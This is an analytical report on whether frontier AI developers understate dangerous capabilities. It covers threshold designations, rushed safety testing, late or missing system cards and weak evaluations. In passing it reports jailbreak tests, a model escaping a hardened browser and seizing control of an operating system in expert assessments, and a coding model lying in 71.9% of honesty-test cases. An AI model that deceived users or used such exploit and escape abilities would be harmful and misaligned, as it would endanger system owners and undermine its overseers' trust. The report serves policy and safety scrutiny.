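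Users of the ordinary version faced refusals and interruptions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. When software uses the model directly, no user is present to approve a flagged action, so the task stops. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would hinder some businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

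OpenAI visibly lost a little goodwill, and perhaps some revenue, in the rollout. *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog hostile to the industry, reports that most paying subscribers could not use the model on the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company gave subscribers extra usage for each day they waited. But the post does not attribute the wait to the Critical designation, and a shortage of computing power could also have caused it. It also puts Astra's price at about two and a half times its predecessor's, so the designation evidently didn't stop OpenAI from charging more.

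### What developers gained

Conceding also has benefits, such as publicity, that reduce C. OpenAI gave the news of 7 August to Axios first, and reporters were writing about Astra's abilities weeks before anyone could buy it. Five days after the release began, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) promoted Astra on OpenAI's website as the world's most intelligent and aligned model and listed cybersecurity among its strengths.

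Conceding a threshold can also earn a developer trust. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and its *Risky Business* recommends this approach to other developers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the training pause of 2026 a positive sign, although much of the credit for the pause belongs to the response to Hugging Face.

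Developers also got expert help from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent before release. The UK institute found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI patched before criminals could use them. For Astra, OpenAI promised similar testing and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. The administration was then working out how to evaluate new models, and early cooperation may give a developer more influence over the rules, though that is speculation.

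Some of the safeguards are worth having whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. A model's weights are among its developer's most valuable property, and ASL-3 security protects them from competitors' spies as well as from terrorists. Anthropic found that limiting outgoing data forced it to learn how data left its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

### The charge that developers exaggerate danger

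Some critics believe developers have the opposite incentive from the one in the decision model. Customers and investors who hear a warning that a model can break into well-defended systems also learn that the model is very powerful. A company can use such a warning to build demand for a product that isn't ready, and in August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading towards stock market listings. If the critics are right, C is negative and developers will concede thresholds too readily.

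The charge has also been made in politics. According to Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Donald Trump called the companies' warnings about the pace of development a scam, and China suspects that the United States only wants to hold back Chinese progress. These accusations are about calls to slow the whole industry down, and whether they are true doesn't depend on what Astra can do.

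The costs of the Astra decision count against the simplest version of the charge, that OpenAI only wanted attention. It could have published the warning without pausing work, extending its monitoring or withholding the features it was promoting. But the costs are weaker evidence than they look, because much of the expense of August 2026 followed from the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI would have borne it even if it had kept Astra at High. Withholding a feature also costs little if the feature is worse than advertised, because few customers would have paid for it.

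Results that only a capable model can produce would be better evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test on browser software. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real. In assessments led by experts, Astra also escaped the protections of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI reported these results about its own product, so independent confirmation would still add a lot. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks from known flaws, is weaker evidence. OpenAI built a newer test because it worried that the answers were in the model's training data.

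Developers also don't need to concede a threshold to advertise. Friar could have praised Astra's cybersecurity skills in the same words if OpenAI had rated it High instead of Critical, and the company would have avoided the requirements that come with Critical. Help with biological weapons isn't a selling point for most customers either. When OpenAI conceded High capability in biology for ChatGPT agent, it rated the agent below High in cybersecurity and reported no improvement on tasks relevant to AI self-improvement, though businesses would pay for abilities in both of those areas.

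Publicity is a poor explanation of why the companies made these concessions, though it may well have made conceding easier. A developer that exaggerates its models' power in general can still resist the specific finding that would oblige it to spend money.

### What precautionary designations leave open

Both companies conceded before they had definite proof, which is evidence against the view that developers always hold out until the facts force them to concede. Anthropic's policy probably helped. As the company explained when it released Opus 4, the policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when Anthropic has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Once Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, the policy left it little choice, although it called the step precautionary. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling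 on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was understandably confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that is treated as if it had.

Anthropic also kept the right to remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. A developer gives up less by conceding a threshold if it can reverse the decision later.

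A developer may make a precautionary designation later than it should have. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, points out that the new product scored much like OpenAI's earlier model o3 on the company's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 without a High rating, even though the model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The commentary argues that OpenAI never explained why o3 could not give novices meaningful help. On this view, the evidence changed little between April and July, and OpenAI kept concluding that its models lacked this ability for at least three months too long.

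OpenAI would argue that small improvements add up and that it has to draw the line somewhere. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Ten questions are too few to settle whether a novice would benefit, and on other tests SecureBio found the two models roughly equal. Honest uncertainty could explain OpenAI's timing just as well as motivated reasoning could. A similar question applies to the models before Astra, whose High ratings critics were disputing in July 2026.

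The timing of the safeguards is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic had been preparing ASL-3 since the previous release, and OpenAI had spent more than a year working on biological risks. Each company announced its concession on the day it launched a product with the safeguards already in place. That timing fits two explanations. The companies may have seen the threshold coming and prepared for it, in line with their safety frameworks, or they may have kept declaring their models incapable of serious harm until conceding would do them little damage.

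Astra is different because OpenAI conceded the threshold while much of the protection was still unfinished, and accepted a pause as a result. This is the best piece of evidence that a developer will concede before it is convenient. But Astra was not yet on sale, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product or disappoint customers, and the Hugging Face incident had already forced it to begin rebuilding its security. Conceding the threshold for a model that millions of people already used would be a harder test.

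Outsiders also see the burden of conceding only when a developer concedes. If developers concede when the burden is light and hold out when it is heavy, these three cases understate how heavy it would have been in the others. To check this, an investigator would need to know when test results first cast doubt on the conclusion that each model was incapable of serious harm, and when its safeguards were ready. If developers regularly conceded soon after the safeguards were ready, rather than soon after the doubt arose, that would be strong evidence that the burden was driving the decision.

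## What company insiders have said about the pressure

While a company is still deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, its staff can feel pressure not to admit that it has, and a few have described this publicly. Their accounts are the only direct evidence about motive, although many of them have reasons to defend or blame the company.

### Anthropic's highest thresholds

The most detailed account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. When the company released the new version in February 2026, he explained his reasons in a long blog post, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic.

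Karnofsky says the trouble came from thresholds that Anthropic had not yet conceded its models had reached. One concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at a level above the one that triggers ASL-3. Another concerned models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach these levels within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require the company to then protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

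He and his colleagues therefore knew that declaring one of these thresholds crossed could badly damage the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. But he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, and he identifies no model, test or rating that the pressure changed.

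Karnofsky's admission that there was pressure deserves more weight than his denial that it swayed decisions. He describes his own experience publicly, under his own name, and his employer might have preferred to keep it quiet. The admission does help his case for rewriting the policy, which he had been pushing for about a year, because a policy that distorts risk assessment is worth replacing. The denial is weaker because people seldom notice their own motivated reasoning. An honest insider could feel the pressure, find every past decision reasonable on review, and still have been swayed on a close call. Critics of the post also pointed out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage.

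Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list the same incentive among the reasons for the rewrite. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, not at Anthropic, and here they relay the company's reasoning without independently confirming it. They also describe a footnote in the old policy that makes the pressure harder to understand. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections, so a concession would not necessarily have led to a pause.

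Karnofsky answers that people inside and outside the company had come to see the policy as a firm promise, which made it very hard to change. He expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop such commitments when they became inconvenient. The decision model uses the C that the developer expects when it decides, so staff who believed that a concession would stop the company's work were under pressure even if a footnote offered a way out.

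Karnofsky does not think thresholds always distort judgement. He credits the old policy with getting many busy teams to build the ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks, because that goal was difficult but achievable. When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it similarly wrote that the policy had sped up its progress on safeguards. This fits the decision model well, because Anthropic conceded a threshold when it could meet the requirements, and the pressure Karnofsky describes came from thresholds with requirements it could not meet.

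He also reports that more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and its successors was high, but could no longer show that it was low. A sincere evaluator could therefore have defended either answer for most of a year, and a wish for one answer can have the most influence when the evidence is this ambiguous.

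### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI insiders have mostly described a different pressure, to finish testing before a launch date. A hurried team finds less, so the company can keep concluding that its models are incapable of serious harm even if no one misjudges a result.

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers completed the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from staff.

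OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future. An unnamed representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team had agreed not to work this way again.

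His account contains the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. In April he had warned the company's leaders that time would be short, and they agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company determined to ignore the results would not have needed the fallback plan, which let OpenAI act on an alarming result and still launch a product on time.

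The week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o system card that more than 100 outside testers had worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Some of that work came after the release, so it could not have informed the original decision to launch.

Many of the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and they were probably right not to fear a catastrophe. A hurried test does little harm when a model is far below a threshold. In its published ratings, OpenAI scored GPT-4o low in three of the framework's four categories and "borderline medium" in the fourth, persuasion. Neither rating prevented a release under the framework then in force, but more testing could most easily have changed the borderline one.

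CyberScoop reported that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework the following April. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and that the company could deal with abuses through its terms of service. His first point is reasonable, and immature testing methods are a plausible explanation for the decision, though a developer that removes a category also no longer has to reach a conclusion about it.

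Two former employees criticised OpenAI's safety work under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark supports the claim of a wider habit but cannot confirm what happened during them. In these remarks, both men described priorities, and neither identified a rating that OpenAI got wrong.

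### From months to days

The complaints were more serious a year later, because the models were much closer to the thresholds. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the claim, and Goldbach's blog post *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025) reproduced the article, so all three publications rely on the same eight people.

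According to people familiar with the matter, some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, had six months before its release, and one of them recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. People familiar with the matter attributed the shorter testing time to competition. One person testing o3 called the rush "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

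OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Whether that reply is convincing depends on how much automation sped up the search for dangerous capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators searching at a steady pace have a 50% chance of finding a hidden capability in two months. In one week, their chance would be about 8%, and they would have to work almost nine times faster to raise it to 50%. If the developer initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the capability, finding nothing in two months would lower that estimate to 11%, but finding nothing in one week at that pace would lower it only to about 19%.

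Automation could easily provide a ninefold gain on a fixed list of questions. It is less likely to help as much in finding capabilities that nobody thought to put on the list, and the GPT-4 tester's recollection suggests that these can take time to find. But GPT-4's evaluators were probably inventing many of their methods as they went and spending some of those six months on work that their successors didn't have to repeat.

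Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that developers who don't test fine-tuned versions of their models could be underestimating the worst risks. OpenAI had committed to running such tests, for example to see whether a fine-tuned model could help make a virus more transmissible. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 would score after the same fine-tuning.

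This is a claim of under-elicitation. It depends less on trusting the witness because outsiders can check part of it against what OpenAI published. People familiar with the tests also said a company might avoid them because they require outside experts, specialised data, engineers' time and computing power. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was confident in its own methods, which it described in its reports. The lack of a recipe is a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would fine-tune an older model and not a newer one.

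A former member of OpenAI's technical staff objected that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the two were "basically identical". If so, the practice does no harm, but someone would have to run the same tests on both versions to confirm that.

OpenAI released o3 that same month without a High rating in biology, despite the model's strong virology results, and AI Lab Watch later questioned that decision. The reported shortage of time therefore affected a conclusion that was already close. The conclusion may still have been right, and more time might not have reversed it, but a longer search would have strengthened OpenAI's case for it.

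### The Preparedness team in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (TNW, 2026) both relayed the Financial Times report.

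An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

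In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether the result is still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

A single team can compare evidence across subjects and is easier to hold responsible for a rating. Specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner, but they may also feel pressure from the engineers' deadlines. That risk is smaller if the leaders report to the head of safety, as OpenAI says they do.

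The sequence of events also counts against the worst interpretation of the reorganisation. OpenAI conceded after the reported change that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so the reorganisation did not prevent a burdensome concession. The reorganisation may still have made later concessions harder, and one decision made weeks after the Hugging Face break-in is poor evidence either way.

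Heidecke, who had defended the pace of testing in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026. TNW reports that the company's ethics lead and chief futurist also left, but gives no reason for any of the three, so the departures are not evidence of protest over capability ratings. Leike again criticised the company to the Financial Times, but he had left two years earlier and had no first-hand knowledge of the new arrangement.

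### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who object to their employer's conduct are more likely to resign and call a reporter than people who approve of it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in mid-2024 that most of OpenAI's employees seemed content and that outsiders still competed for jobs there. A handful of critics in a large company is not enough to show what the typical evaluator thinks.

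The reports may also share sources. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarises a Wall Street Journal article from later that year in which employees again described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether any of the people who spoke to the Journal also spoke to the Post or, in 2025, to the Financial Times. Three reports drawn from one circle of colleagues would be weaker evidence than three independent ones. However, the reports agree on the main facts, and OpenAI has confirmed some of them. The Preparedness representative acknowledged the single week, and the company acknowledged the shorter timeframes but disputed that they made its tests worse.

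Insiders' silence is not good evidence that they are satisfied. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public. Staff who own shares would also lose money if a warning hurt the company. The few people who took part in a decision can best say whether the developer judged an unwelcome result more harshly than a welcome one, and most of them still work there.

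## Late, thin and missing safety reports

Outsiders who cannot question a developer's staff can still read its system cards. When a developer publishes a card late or leaves out test results, outsiders have to trust its conclusion that the model is incapable of serious harm. Several leading developers did this in 2025. The table lists the best-known cases and two later releases for comparison.

| Model | Public release | First safety document | Gap | Main omission | Company's explanation |
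|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | Weeks | All results, until the card appeared | None reported |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page card, 16 April; fuller report, 27 June | About 3 weeks; about 3 months for the fuller report | Detailed safety results, in the first card | The model was a preview |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Short card, by 9 April | None reported | Detail | None reported |
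| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | Never filled | All dangerous-capability results | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | 42 days | Radiological and nuclear tests | None reported |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card of the same date | None | – | – |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | Before 7 April 2026 | Card dated 7 April | Unknown, but after release | Names of outside testers | None reported |

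A missing card does not prove that a developer skipped its tests. OpenAI launched Deep Research without a card for the tool, which searches the web and writes long reports. The company did give the newsletter Transformer some information about its safety testing on request.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's promises

Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and published no safety document with it. Critics pointed to two promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had agreed to publish reports on significant new public releases more powerful than the industry's frontier. The reports were to include safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities when the results could be published responsibly.

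At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, to be open about its risk assessments, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in them. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that the companies could withhold details that were too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, but were still expected to share them with their home governments.

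Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as more powerful than its rivals, so the White House promise applied to it. The report's due date is less clear, because the passages that critics quoted set no deadline and leave open whether a preview counts as a release. Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before launch and that a report was "forthcoming". Two weeks later it published the six-page card, called the charge of broken promises "inaccurate", and said that a fuller report would follow with the final version. That report came out in late June. Google launched the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in November, so outsiders lacked the fuller report for about two-fifths of the time between the two launches.

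Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the first card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his two possible explanations for the gap. Google might not have finished its safety tests, which would mean it released the model without the evidence it needed. Or it might have finished them but had a policy of withholding the results until the full launch, so its conclusions could have been sound but nobody outside Google could check them. Google's later conduct fits the second explanation better, though only Google has said that it tested the model before launch.

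In August 2025, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments and called this "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's reply that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. In April, the company had not answered Fortune when it asked whether the institute was involved. The August statement gave no dates, so readers still couldn't tell whether the institute had finished testing before the model's public release.

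The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its outside testers along with the dates of their tests. Clearer original pledges would have made the first two requests unnecessary.

### The "not a frontier model" exemption

OpenAI said from the start that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The company's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI also argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with a model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

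The exemption fits the wording of the White House promise, which covered only models beyond the industry's frontier. There is also a reasonable safety argument for it, since a developer's weaker models should lack any dangerous capability that its strongest model lacks. OpenAI published a full card for the stronger o3 two days after launching GPT-4.1.

But that argument requires GPT-4.1 to be weaker than o3 at everything that matters for the harm, and o3's higher scores on many benchmarks don't establish that. It also assumes OpenAI was right about o3, which AI Lab Watch disputed. A capability threshold is meant to stay fixed while the frontier moves with each better model, so a model can be well behind the frontier and still be over the threshold.

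In its launch announcement for GPT-4.1, OpenAI told customers that paid graders preferred the model's websites to those of the older GPT-4o 80% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4.1 would have exceeded GPT-4o's "borderline medium" rating for persuasion, a category the company dropped that same week.

VentureBeat later reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, and 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts. Such tests measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, so they cannot support the conclusion that it is incapable of serious harm.

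### Grok 4's first six weeks

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft, which offers the model to its customers. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not published a safety report for the model. According to Futurism, Boaz Barak, a researcher at the rival company OpenAI, complained that xAI had published nothing about dangerous-capability tests and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done".

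xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) eventually showed that the company had tested the model, and that the results were alarming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, against 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions they scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4% for experts.

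xAI acknowledged that the model's biology abilities significantly exceeded those of experts, and relied on filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. It kept an inability argument for cyberattacks, where it judged the model weaker than a human professional. For radiological and nuclear weapons it ran no tests, and argued instead that governments restrict the information and materials.

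For six weeks, the public could use a model that beat experts at virology while its developer published no safety results. Readers cannot tell from the card how well xAI protected the model during that time, because it describes the safeguards in place in August but not when xAI added each one.

xAI's next release shows how outsiders can use a card. The company's new safety framework required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. About a week after publishing this rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. AI Lab Watch caught the breach by reading the model's card, and described it in an addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported it too. xAI had argued in the card that the model was for coding and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. The rule concerned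 honesty and not weapons, but the incentive is the same for any test result, since xAI would have escaped this criticism by publishing nothing.

### What detailed reports leave out

A report published on time can still contain too little for a reader to check its conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a report should state, for instance, how many questions a test contains, how humans score on it and how the developer elicited the model's answers. Two analysts separately scored the reporting on most of the tests, settled differences with a third, and invited the companies to object.

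The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on launch day, while Google published its fuller report, the one counted here, in June 2025, about three months after launch. Google therefore didn't use the extra time to document these tests more thoroughly than its rivals, though it may have documented other parts of the report more thoroughly.

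All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria, two of which bear directly on conclusions that a model is incapable of serious harm. No developer fully described how it tried to draw out its model's capabilities, so readers cannot judge whether a low score reflects a lack of capability or inadequate testing. No developer stated concretely which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion, either. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a developer changed its standard after an unwelcome result.

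Missing context can also make a model look less capable. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But it had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single right answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have been ignoring it to hide progress. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts to Google's chart, the model beat them on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

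The sample is only three reports, all from companies that disclosed more than most. The analysts also say that reasonable people could score some criteria differently.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies in less depth, scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had disclosed. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could contest the results.

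The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 is poor evidence that safety reporting got worse. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the set of companies had also changed. Many of the questions also have little to do with safety. The first 28 concern training data, computing and energy, and in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, OpenAI earned only one of those 28 points, for naming its web crawler.

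Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that high capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results could bring lawsuits. If that's right, developers more readily publish results that are good for business, as one would expect if commercial pressure also affected their conclusions.

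The index assesses one flagship model per company, so OpenAI got credit for o3 and lost no points for GPT-4.1. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, which shows a company can be very open if it chooses. But IBM estimated that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and the maker of such a small model probably has few alarming results to disclose.

### Whether practice has improved

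Google's record has improved in at least one respect. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the date of each card's latest update. The date for Gemini 3 Pro is its launch day, so that card cannot have been late. In 2025 Google said it would publish a full safety report "once per model family", and Bankston worried that specialised versions would no longer get their own results. Google now has 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, many of them for smaller or specialised models, though the number of cards doesn't measure how much safety evidence they contain.

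The same list makes lateness hard to measure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives only 27 June 2025 and omits the April card. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026 according to 9to5Google, it gives 13 October. That could be the date of the first card or of a revision.

xAI went from publishing no cards to publishing them regularly. It followed the Grok 4 card with xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came when the model was already public, and mentions outside testers without naming them. It does include human scores for several biology tests, and these let a reader spot a mistake. xAI wrote that the model did worse than humans on a test about cloning genes, but its own table gives the model 67% and humans 60%. In its card for the later Grok 4.5, xAI described the document's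 primary purpose as detailing the model's strengths and limitations, to show where it is most useful. That purpose is closer to a product guide's than to a safety report's.

A card can also go out of date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) observes that developers rarely update their documentation after major capability updates, so a card can still say a model is incapable of serious harm after the model has changed. Customers do not seem to push developers to improve their documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) studied models that anyone can download and found that whether a card included safety terms depended mostly on who had made the model. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documented it.

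### Dangerous models or hurried releases

In 2025, models closer to a threshold did not tend to have later safety reports. We would expect that pattern if developers delayed reports to protect doubtful inability conclusions. OpenAI published o3's card on launch day, even though the model had outscored most expert virologists, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4, for which it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The cards for Deep Research and Grok 4, whose developers also had strong biology results, were late. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, which it considered weaker than o3.

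Haste explains some of this. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same week and wrote a system card only for o3, the stronger model, as a rushed team might. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that companies were under more pressure than before to be first and fastest. But OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same pressure and still published some reports on time, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

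Company policy fits these cases better than a reaction to bad results does. Google published its fuller report only with the final version, and OpenAI exempted models behind the frontier. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI had never published a card for any model before August 2025. Releasing Grok 4 without one was therefore normal for xAI, and the model's virology scores need not have been the reason. A policy that a company sets before seeing any results cannot be a reaction to bad ones, but it can still serve the company's interests. Google's policy allowed three months of public use before outsiders could examine the full results.

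This comparison has a gap that more cases would not fix. Outsiders learn how close a model came to a threshold mainly from what its developer publishes, so they can judge this for o3 and Grok 4 but not for GPT-4.1. If a developer withheld a card because the results were bad, that model would be missing too.

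## How much capability weak testing misses

Even a complete and timely safety report understates a model's capabilities if the tests behind it were weak. Measuring the gap requires testing the same model again with more effort or scoring the same runs differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, collected three such comparisons in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). On one set of Meta's cyber tests, the score rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers redid the tests. On part of an AI research test, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when METR, an independent testing organisation, ran it. Google DeepMind changed its score on that test from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

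These gaps are large enough to overturn many conclusions that a model lacks a capability. But they do not all measure the same thing, and two of them may depend more on how the tests were scored than on how much effort went into the testing.

### Meta's cyber tests

Meta published its tests in April 2024 in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues). In the set behind the 5% figure, a model reads a short program containing a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets overlong input spill into neighbouring memory, and has to write an input that exploits it. Software generates the programs at random, so models can't have memorised the answers. Overwriting the memory earns half a mark, and overwriting it with the right value earns a full mark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 of a mark. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack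 or defence.

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that Meta's set-up was unrealistically hard. In Meta's test, the model received the whole program and had to reply with only the attack string, with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Their system also checked automatically whether an attack had worked. They tested four models both ways, and the table gives the average scores.

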